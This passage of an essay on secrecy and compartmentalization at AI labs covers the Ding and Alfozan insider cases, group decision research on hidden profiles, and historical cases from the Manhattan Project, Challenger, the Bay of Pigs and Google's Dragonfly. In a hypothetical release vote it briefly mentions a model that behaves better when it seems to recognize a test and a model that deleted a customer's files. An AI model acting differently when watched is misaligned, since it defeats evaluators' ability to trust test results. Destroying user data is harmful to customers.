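Compartments would probably have done less to stop Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets, because his job required access to much of this technology. Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centers. According to prosecutors quoted in OODA Loop's *Google employee charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), that work gave him access to the hardware infrastructure, the software platform and the AI models that ran on them. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes a Justice Department official as saying that Ding had "abused his privileged access".

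The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that the evidence could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

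The stolen material covered Google's AI chips, a networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. A strict need-to-know rule might have kept some of the hardware designs from Ding, a software engineer, but presumably not the software he was helping to write. Better monitoring looks more promising, and it would not have required Google to hide anything from his colleagues. Prosecutors said that Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, and the later indictment put the total at more than 1,000. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* described how he allegedly avoided detection by copying material into Apple's Notes application and converting it to PDFs before uploading it. Google's investigator confronted him only in December 2023.

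The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a fired engineer from OpenAI's ChatGPT team, has not gone to trial. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. A grand jury indicted him on that single count on 27 October, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers describe him as an overcurious tinkerer with no worse intentions. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gave the trial date as 20 January 2027.

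The criminal complaint alleges that Alfozan hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reported that OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, prosecutors later said his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting with a foreign government. They also accused him of photographing a confidential document about a deal with another company.

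The rule already made the room a kind of compartment. If the allegations are true, it kept Alfozan out of the meetings but did not keep their contents from him. It also made spying harder, because he had to build a device, hide it and go back to check on it, while someone in the meetings could have taken notes without attracting attention. OpenAI found the device in a routine check, but prosecutors say he had recorded dozens of meetings by then.

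OpenAI said it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The accusations mostly concern meetings and deals, which fall outside the definition of an algorithmic insight used by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They supply some of the missing security argument for keeping contracts from a lab's own researchers, since a foreign government negotiating with OpenAI would benefit from knowing what the company's executives say in private. The argument is weaker if nobody passed the recordings on. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* noted that the original complaint did not establish any Saudi government role. Prosecutors have since alleged frequent contact with people linked to that government, but the charge has not changed.

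### When an employee can ask an AI

Prosecutors say Alfozan also used OpenAI's AI tools. According to Antena 3, he repeatedly asked Codex about the company's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he allegedly asked for any internal context about the meeting, including Slack messages. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reported that investigators found he had accessed a folder titled "Saudi Gov Docs".

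The size of OpenAI's shared repository no longer protects it much from AI agents, because an agent can search everything an employee is allowed to open and combine details from files that reveal little separately. The same is true of a company's messages and documents. Open documentation is therefore less private than it used to be, even if nobody's permissions have changed.

This changes what n should mean in the leak formula. Suppose 2,000 employees can open the files on a new training method, but only 50 have worked closely enough with it to know it exists. With p at 0.5%, those 50 give a 22% chance of a leak in a year. Once anyone can find the method by asking, n moves towards 2,000. It won't reach 2,000, because most employees will never ask, but a spy will. So will an intruder using a stolen account, who may have only a few hours before someone notices. Hacktron's researchers read files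 in OpenAI's repository through ChatGPT.

A lab can respond by limiting what the AI tool retrieves for each person. This is also compartmentalization, and like the transfer alerts at ISL3, it would hinder both a spy and an employee who was uneasy about a Saudi partnership.

AI tools also help the people looking for spies. The complaint against Alfozan relied partly on questions he asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms and calendars, and OpenAI said it used its own models to work out where the recorder came from. A lab could therefore leave some searches unrestricted and investigate suspicious ones, although it might not catch a thief until after the secrets were taken.

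### What compartments cannot stop

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A rival needs only a lab's public model to do this, and it gets some of that model's abilities but not the methods that produced them. To prevent distillation, a lab has to watch or limit its customers rather than its researchers.

It is hard to say how much distillation has helped OpenAI's rivals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite public reports suggesting that DeepSeek matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They attribute this partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek copied OpenAI. They also note that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training covered only the final run, while analysts estimate its total hardware spending at well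 over $500 million.

Some methods become visible once the product is on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as something outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no sign. The Strawberry tent could therefore hide the basic idea only until OpenAI released o1, but could keep protecting the details of how the company trained the model. Competitors may also discover a method independently, however few people at the first lab know about it.

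Employees who leave take their knowledge with them. If a tenth of staff leave each year, a compartment of 20 people loses two who know the secret. A nondisclosure agreement forbids them to repeat it, but they still remember which experiments failed, and a new employer benefits if they avoid those experiments. Compartments limit what most departing staff can take, but they help least with the specialists inside them, whom a rival would most like to hire.

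Both insider cases involved offers from abroad. A Chinese startup offered Ding the job of chief technology officer while he was still at Google, and he later founded his own company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that one of his company's documents cited experience with Google's computing platform and claimed that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding had stolen files, but his company also used the document to advertise what its people knew. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. If he had simply changed jobs, an access list could not have removed what he already knew.

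Executives also need information from across the compartments to decide which methods go into the next model and which partners get access to it. They know the most, and their meetings bring together information that the lab otherwise keeps separate. According to the complaint, people used the room with the hidden recorder to discuss research, products, business opportunities and dealings with governments. Suppose ten executives know all 100 secrets in the imaginary lab, and each still has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year. The chance that at least one of them leaks, possibly giving away everything, is then about 5%, and the lab can't lower that chance by adding more compartments among other staff.

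## What does a group lose when its members know different things?

When the members of a group know different things, they can agree on an option that most of them would have rejected if they had known all the facts. This can happen in any company where people specialize. Compartmentalization makes it more likely, because each person knows fewer of the facts and is forbidden to have some of the conversations in which colleagues would combine what they know.

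### Three conditions for informed dissent

Informed dissent is objection by someone who knows that a decision is pending, has the relevant facts and can reach the people who will decide. Compartmentalization can remove any one of these conditions and leave the other two.

Suppose FrontierOrg, RAND's invented company, is negotiating to supply a model to a foreign ministry. One engineer knows all the model's weaknesses and talks to the chief executive every week, but she won't object to the negotiation if only the deals team knows about it. OpenAI's staff may have been in the same position before they learned of the company's plans from the press.

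A second employee hears about the deal at a company meeting where anyone may ask questions, but the test results are in a compartment he can't access. He can say that he is uneasy, but if an executive replies that the tests went well, he has no way to dispute it.

A third employee ran the tests and knows about the deal. Her compartment agreement forbids her to discuss the results with anyone outside it, and the head of her compartment thinks the failures were minor. She can argue with him, but not with anyone who could overrule him. Announcing the deal to the whole company would help the engineer but not her.

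### Six people and one release

A group can also have all the relevant facts without any one member knowing enough of them. Imagine six people at a lab are voting on whether to release a model. All six know four facts in its favor: it beats a rival's model on the usual tests, it is cheap to run, customers are asking for it, and it passed the standard safety checks. Each also knows one reason to hold back that the other five do not. One knows that some of the test questions got into the training data. Another has seen the model behave better when it seems to recognize a test. The reasons known to the other four, one each, are a filter that fails in several languages, an outside review that lasted only two days, an unrepaired flaw in the servers, and an early customer whose files the model deleted.

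If every fact counts equally, each person sees four reasons to release and one to wait, so all six vote for release. Together, the group has six reasons to wait and four to release. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best option becomes clear only when the members combine what they know.

Almost everyone has to speak up to correct the mistake. Someone who mentions their own fact still learns only what the others mention.

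| People who mention their fact | What each speaker then knows (release–wait) | What each silent member then knows (release–wait) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4–1 |
| 3 | 4–3 | 4–4 |
| 4 | 4–4 | 4–5 |
| 5 | 4–5 | 4–6 |
| 6 | 4–6 | – |

Five people must mention their facts before everyone sees more reasons to wait than to release. If each person independently has a 50% chance of doing so, at least five will speak up only about 11% of the time. If the chance is 80%, at least five will speak up about 66% of the time.

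The facts in favor of release are more likely to come up, because all six people know them. If each person has the same even chance of mentioning a given fact, at least one of them will do so 98% of the time. This figure also comes from the leak formula, with p now the chance that a person mentions the fact in a meeting. When fewer people know something, it is less likely to leak, but it is also less likely to come up when it matters.

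In an open company, the six could at least talk freely. If each person's facts are in a separate compartment, each needs permission to share them. Each has to decide whether to ask while seeing only one small worry against four good reasons to go ahead.

The example depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that all facts matter equally. An employee who had found something truly alarming would probably not count it as one point against four, so the example fits dangers that look minor until someone adds them up. The second is that all the good news is common knowledge and all the bad news is private. If a lab hid both evenly, each person would have a small but fair sample and would probably lean the right way. Compartments could also hide reassuring facts, such as a repair to a known flaw, and lead staff to oppose a safe release. This is a guess, but labs seem more likely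 to spread good news widely, since they want to promote a launch and flaws are sensitive.

### What the experiments found

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four psychology students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C each had four strengths and four weaknesses. The candidates' other attributes were neutral. In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read all of A's weaknesses but only two of his strengths, and saw a more flattering selection of facts about a rival, who was B in some groups and either B or C in others. Together, the four students still had every fact, and the researchers had warned them that their descriptions might differ.

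Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion did not make up for the divided information. In the version that favored B, his support among individual students rose from 61% before they talked to 75% afterwards. After discussion, the students remembered more of the winner's strengths, most of which they had all read beforehand, but not a significantly greater share of his weaknesses.

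Later research has mostly confirmed this. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. Groups made better decisions when their members mentioned more of their unshared facts, with a correlation of 0.56. The degree to which discussion focused on those facts was more weakly related to decision quality, with a correlation of 0.25. In the release example, too, five people each mentioning their facts once would help more than one person repeating a single fact. The correlations can't prove that pooling facts caused the better decisions, since able groups may do both. But Stasser and Titus assigned students to conditions at random, so dividing the information very probably caused the worse choices in their experiment.

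Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid participants for choosing correctly, but their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. But in the faculty-hiring task in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024), 23 of 44 groups chose correctly. Those participants could make notes to use in the discussion, while Stasser and Titus had collected the descriptions before the discussion, which may explain some of the difference in results.

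### From student groups to a company

Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the failures. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organizations, working in groups of three. Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) chose the best candidate, almost the same rate as among the students. The board members rated their confidence at about five out of seven on average, and confident groups were no more likely to be right.

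Still, the board members had 10 minutes to memorize facts about invented people and 15 to reach a decision. Staff at a lab may have weeks, can reread documents and usually know who is responsible for what. Nicholson and colleagues list an experiment in which making it clearer who knew what improved both the exchange of information and the decision. Strict compartments take away some of this advantage. At ISL5, for example, Dr. Chen did not know who worked in ALPINE.

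The participants also had advantages that compartmentalization can remove. They all knew that a decision was pending, could share anything they remembered, and sat in the same room as everyone who would decide. Other things being equal, a lab that withholds any of these from its staff should expect to do worse than the groups in the experiments.

But the same results suggest that openness has limits, because most of these groups were free to pool their facts and didn't. If a lab removed its compartments but its specialists still read only their own files, its meetings would resemble the groups that succeeded 18% of the time, not those that succeeded 83% of the time. Openness probably helps most before a meeting, by letting people read one another's work so that they start the discussion with more facts in common.

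Compartments may also discourage employees from sharing information they are allowed to share. Across 72 studies and 4,795 groups, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, found that people shared less information when their knowledge overlapped less. Employees of a compartmentalized lab might therefore stop asking for summaries they could have had.

### Challenger, and secrecy that nobody intended

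Staff can miss a danger even when no rules require secrecy. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger launched in cold weather that engineers had warned could damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets. It broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a chapter to what she calls "structural secrecy". According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, this means that the division of labor, and the barriers between work groups and levels of management, kept anyone from putting all the information together.

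Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it, although she had expected to find managers who broke the rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Structural secrecy was only part of her explanation. Another part was that people at NASA came to accept the problems with the seals as a tolerable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes poor communication between the layers of the agency as compounding this.

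An AI lab would have some structural secrecy even without compartments. A data engineer and a safety tester might never read each other's reports because they are busy. Anyone who blames a compartment for a bad decision therefore has to show that the missing fact would otherwise have reached someone who could use it. Deliberate and structural secrecy can also reinforce each other. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary by the American patient-safety service AHRQ PSNet, lists a tendency toward secrecy within NASA's silos as a factor that worsened the scattering of knowledge.

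Dissent can fail even when the dissenters are well informed, as it did in the hours before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, knew the launch was coming and had data from earlier flights. They advised their managers not to launch below 53°F, but the managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The engineers had come close to meeting all three conditions for informed dissent, but they did not have enough data to persuade NASA.

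### Facts without influence

A person who is right can lose the argument even among equals. In the study by Coffeng and colleagues, none of the 18 three-person groups in which nobody initially favored the best candidate chose him. Only two of the 16 groups with one initial supporter did, compared with five of the seven groups with two. Likewise, every group of students with divided information that chose Candidate A had started with at least two members who favored him. Giving the facts to one more employee may therefore change nothing, especially when that employee has to persuade their bosses.

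Giving the information to many employees is more promising, because more of them would favor the better option before discussion begins. When eight board members read the complete profiles in a trial of the materials, all eight chose the best candidate on their own. Two-thirds of the fully informed students preferred candidate A before discussion. Wider access could therefore improve a decision without a lone dissenter having to persuade anyone. Executives would still have to care what their staff think, since employees don't normally vote on a lab's releases.

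### Would separate teams judge more independently?

Keeping teams apart can make their collective judgment more accurate, because people who confer can copy one another's mistakes, while the mistakes of people who judge separately may cancel out. If nine teams each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If eight of them follow the first, that figure falls to 70%.

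Experiments support part of this argument by showing that hearing opinions too early does harm. Nicholson and colleagues describe a study in which people solved hidden profiles 61% of the time when they learned nothing about other members' preferences, and 28% of the time when they were told. When groups met face to face, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% if they did the reverse.

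But separate teams are not independent in the sense the arithmetic requires if they all rely on the same incomplete facts. The six people voting on the release never influenced one another, yet all were wrong. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example with three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different exonerating one. Each would separately judge the suspect guilty, so the majority verdict would be guilty, even though the combined evidence favors acquittal three to two.

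Groups in the face-to-face experiment did best when members shared facts but withheld opinions. Compartmentalization tends to have the opposite effect, because it keeps facts from people who may all know that the chief executive wants to launch. Someone who values independent judgment should want two teams to see the same evidence and keep their conclusions from each other until both have written them down.

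Stasser and Titus expected groups split between B and C to search harder and discover A. But these groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that mostly leaned towards B, and the difference was not significant. However, Nicholson and colleagues cite a later experiment in which introducing a dissenting minority improved both the exchange of information and the decision. Teams that reach different conclusions may therefore be useful to a lab, provided they meet and can explain why they differ.

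### Do small groups speak more frankly?

An employee may tell eight trusted colleagues that a safety test was worthless but never write it in a channel that 3,000 people can read and a reporter might quote. If everyone expects a large forum to leak, people may raise their real objections only in private, and a company with open channels could still have very little open debate.

This seems plausible, but the research supports it only indirectly. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a case. When members had clues that nobody else had, groups of people who knew each other, or of two such people and a stranger, did best. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. The researchers concluded that people who knew each other pooled their information. This is evidence that familiarity helps people share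 what they know, and members of a small project team might well be familiar with each other, but it isn't evidence that small size or secrecy helps. Sharika and colleagues found no sign that group size affected the outcome, though their groups had only three to six people. Neither experiment compared a confidential meeting with one that might leak.

Trust can also make people reluctant to spoil an agreement. Nicholson and colleagues cite research in which groups that valued critical thought did better on a hidden profile than groups that valued consensus. A team that has worked in secret for a year on a project it believes in could value either critical thought or consensus.

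How well people inside a tent can debate also depends on whether they all know the same facts. If OpenAI's early tents did give people "everything or nothing", their members would have been like the fully informed students, and the group would mainly have lost whatever outsiders knew. Under the later, piecemeal access, six people could be in a meeting where each knew one fact that the others didn't.

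## What did earlier secret projects do to internal argument?

Secrecy weakened internal argument in the Manhattan Project, the Bay of Pigs invasion and Google's Dragonfly search engine, but the consequences varied. Officials delayed and then filed away the atomic scientists' petition, though President Truman would probably have used the bomb anyway. CIA planners shut out analysts who could have challenged one of their main assumptions. Google's employees objected as soon as they learned about Dragonfly from the press, and the company eventually dropped it.

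### One task for each worker

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, wanted each worker to understand "his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more" (from his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his*, 2025). Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, only Groves knew about the entire project.

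Groves also kept things from his superiors. In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he discussed an engineering problem in separating uranium, which he considered his own to solve. He said he would not have told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, anything "about what really counted". He added that nobody in Stimson's position should have given him so much freedom.

Leo Szilard, the physicist whose early secrecy had inspired Amodei, came to believe that compartmentalization was crippling the work. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) set out his complaints for Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's wartime research. From the autumn of 1940, officials had stopped groups working on related uranium problems from exchanging views freely. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi studied fission, while Harold Urey studied how to separate the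 kind of uranium that a bomb needs. This created a hidden profile, because the facts that showed separated uranium could make a small bomb were split between the two groups. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements, but they had too little contact with Urey to realize what was possible. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, did realize it, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

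After the war, Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months because scientists could not put "2 and 2" together, as *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* reported. This is the estimate of one participant who had long wanted scientists to have more authority. Some of his other examples concern scientists' lack of influence rather than secrecy. Nearly all the scientists who knew the engineering firm Stone & Webster thought it was the wrong choice to build the plutonium plant and said so freely in the laboratory, but officials took four months to agree.

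Szilard was also too pessimistic about the results. He gave the gas-diffusion plant for separating uranium and the reactors for making plutonium about an even chance of success, and both worked. Groves could fairly reply that physicists saw only part of the job. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood their work as crucial but only one of many critical components.

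### More open discussion at Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer obtained an exception to compartmentalization for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. He argued that its scientists had to communicate freely with each other, and conceded that this would require tight controls on what left the site. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the laboratory gave written material to anyone who could work more effectively with it and did not regulate conversation, although it urged people to think before speaking. This rule allowed more sharing than one that gives people only what their task requires.

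The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that it included too much discussion of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it raised morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of other sites' production schedules, even though Los Alamos needed them. *Here's your damned organization chart* recounts that the physicist Edward Condon resigned in April 1943 because he found Los Alamos still too compartmentalized.

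The openness at Los Alamos also created a security risk. Two scientists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the design of the bomb. As with Ding at Google, stricter compartments might have limited what they could pass on but probably would not have stopped them.

### The Franck Report

The best-known objections to using the bomb on Japan came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had worked on producing plutonium. They began after 2 June 1945, when the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, briefed his staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, the group under Stimson that was advising on the bomb. The committee had just recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Compton believed that scientists should take part in the decision, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

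Nine days later, seven of the staff had written a reply, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of other nations. They argued that a surprise attack would make it much harder to agree on international control afterwards. Without an agreement, they expected an arms race to begin at once, and thought other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949.) They added that if control was impossible and a race inevitable, the United States should delay showing anyone that the bomb worked.

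James Franck, the committee's chairman, took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so Franck presented it to an assistant. Compton had attached a note criticizing the committee for ignoring the lives that using the bomb might save. Four days later the Interim Committee's scientific panel (Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, later remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

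The Chicago scientists' objection reached people near the top, but the scientists got no answer that they could dispute. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, but his assistant George Harrison summarized its basic arguments for him on 26 June (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). The scientific panel had also told the Interim Committee that their scientific colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb.

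### The petition

Szilard tried to reach Truman directly. His first petition asked the president to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. Szilard writes in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* that it drew 59 signatures in Chicago, but that he never submitted it and softened the wording to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed it.

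The total number of signers is less certain. Howard Gest, a chemist at Oak Ridge who signed a version that circulated there, later searched the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted about 152 signers across three petitions, including at least 67 at Oak Ridge. He counted 67 Chicago signers of the final text, slightly fewer than the 70 names on the published list.

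Secrecy limited that number. Many workers didn't know they were making a bomb, so only a small group at each site knew enough to consider signing (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). At Oak Ridge, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable weapon existed. The security concern was real, since the petition referred to "the atomic bombs at our disposal", but the ban also meant that nobody there could collect signatures against using the bomb without breaking the rule.

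At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate the petition, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having agreed, although Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who doubts that the two men ever disagreed about it. Los Alamos had the freest technical discussion of any site, which helped people build the bomb, but it produced no signatures. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that dissent began in Chicago partly because the scientists there had largely finished their part and had more time and distance to think.

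Groves later said he had told everyone on the project to telephone him directly about anything that might delay it by even a day. But the petition had to go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July. Colonel Kenneth Nichols sent it on to Groves on 25 July, the day the Army issued the order to use the bombs, and Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August. Harrison put it in a secret file, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

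In a 1946 memorandum that Gest reproduces, an officer, Gordon Arneson, explained why nobody had forwarded Szilard's petition to the White House. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the scientific panel, and that the president was abroad. Stimson's diary for 1 August, transcribed by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), places him at the War Department that day, although some accounts say he was in Europe as well. He was talking to Harrison and Groves about publishing an official history of the project. The last chapter of that history, *General Summary*, argues that the people of a free country should debate the questions the bomb raised.

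Groves was meanwhile looking for evidence against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about a meeting with Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). After the war, Groves had the petition classified again, and it stayed secret until 1958. An officer told Szilard the likely reason was that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Someone also drew up lists marking the signers as "Important" or "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text with the signers' job titles, infers that officials used these lists to retaliate, which is plausible but unproven.

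### One poll, two majorities

In July 1945 Compton had Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. Section chiefs showed the options to one scientist at a time, and each scientist put a number in an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions polled took part (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*).

| Preferred use of the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
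| Whatever was militarily most effective in ending the war quickly | 23 | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| A demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| A public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Secrecy, and no use in this war | 3 | 2% |

Adding the first two rows gives 61% for military use in Japan, which is how Nichols summarized the poll in his memoir. Adding the second and third gives 72% for a demonstration and another chance to surrender before full use. Both sums are correct, and both include the second row, the most popular option, which was ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" might have meant bombing an empty bay or a naval base full of sailors.

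Nichols, who wanted the bomb used, interpreted the scientists' opinions for his superior, Groves. He wrote in his covering letter that the petitions and other papers, taken together, generally supported the existing plans, but only 15% of those polled had clearly chosen to use the bomb without a demonstration. The scientists could not easily correct him because they had voted in secret and had no opportunity to discuss what the options meant.

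### Would the scientists have changed anything?

Historians disagree about how much Truman had left to decide. According to Burr, Gar Alperovitz and Sherwin think he made a real choice, while Barton Bernstein thinks he never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb. Robert Norris says Truman decided not to override existing plans. If Bernstein is right, a petition in late July was too late, no matter how quickly it traveled. Gest regretted that the petition never reached Truman, but agreed with Bernstein that the project's momentum was too great.

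Less of the petition was new to Truman than its signers could have known. In June, Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Japan who was then acting secretary of state, had urged him to clarify the surrender terms by promising to keep the emperor. An early draft of the Allied proclamation included that promise, but Secretary of State James Byrnes had it removed. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and rejected it. In September 1944, Bush and the chemist James Conant had already given Stimson the warning about an arms race.

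Ralph Bard's case suggests that access alone would not have been enough. As under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, he met all three conditions for informed dissent, but his argument on 27 June for a preliminary warning to Japan changed nothing. Leaders would have found it harder to treat him as a lone dissenter if they had known that most of the Chicago scientists polled also wanted Japan to have some kind of warning.

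### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to try to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, had planned the invasion without officially telling Robert Amory, the head of the agency's analysts. The secrecy did more to exclude Amory's staff than to hide the plan from Castro, because American newspapers were reporting that exiles were training for an invasion.

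The analysts could have helped most by predicting what Cubans would do after the landing. Their estimates described Castro as firmly in control and likely to grow stronger. In an internal inquiry completed in October 1961, Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, found that the agency had no intelligence showing that large numbers of Cubans would join the invaders. He also criticized it for not having capable people outside the operation appraise the plan, and for not telling President Kennedy that success had become doubtful.

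Bissell's deputy, Tracy Barnes, disputed this in a formal reply that put much of the blame on Kennedy's decision to cancel air strikes shortly before the landing. Some colleagues also suspected Kirkpatrick, a rival of Bissell's, of settling scores. The analysts would have given Kennedy an assessment from people who had not spent a year preparing the invasion, though he could have overruled them and gone ahead.

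*Victims of Groupthink* (1972), by the psychologist Irving Janis, looked instead at the people who did have access. Janis argued that Kennedy's advisers valued agreement so much that they suppressed their doubts about the Bay of Pigs invasion, a pattern he called groupthink. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, opposed the invasion in memos to Kennedy but said little in the main meetings, and later reproached himself for not saying more. Senator William Fulbright spoke against it at one meeting but didn't persuade the group.

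Roderick Kramer reconsidered the case in 1998 with records that Janis had not seen. He thought Kennedy paid close attention to the political cost of canceling a plan he had inherited from President Eisenhower, so conformity among his advisers explains less of the decision. If Kramer is right, an open review by the analysts would have helped only if Kennedy had feared a failed invasion more than an embarrassing cancellation. But secrecy probably affected that calculation too, because a president who hears about the risks mainly from the people who planned the invasion will tend to underestimate the chance of failure.

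### Dragonfly

Google's case is closer to that of an AI lab. In August 2018 Ryan Gallagher reported in The Intercept that Google had been developing a search app for China, code-named Dragonfly, since the spring of 2017. The app would have hidden results about subjects such as human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it.

Gallagher reported in November that the project's leaders had also sidelined some of its reviewers. Yonatan Zunger, a former Google engineer who had worked on Dragonfly's privacy review, said that the head of Google's China operations had kept privacy and security staff out of meetings and tried to limit their scrutiny. These reviewers could have assessed whether the Chinese authorities might use the app to identify people from their searches. Google denied bypassing them, saying it never cut short its privacy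 reviews, and described the project as exploratory. A company could reasonably want to explore an idea before thousands of people argue about it, but that is a weak reason to exclude reviewers whose job is to examine products before launch.

Once the story was public, about 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned in protest. According to Gallagher, members of the privacy team learned from his articles that Dragonfly's engineers had been studying searches from a Chinese website Google owned. They confronted the executives in charge, and Google cut off the engineers' access to the data, which badly damaged the project. In July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

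Staff deserve only part of the credit, because human rights groups and members of Congress had also objected, and Vice President Mike Pence had publicly told Google to stop. But the employees' response shows that their earlier silence did not mean they consented. Almost none of them had known there was anything to object to.

### What carries over to AI companies

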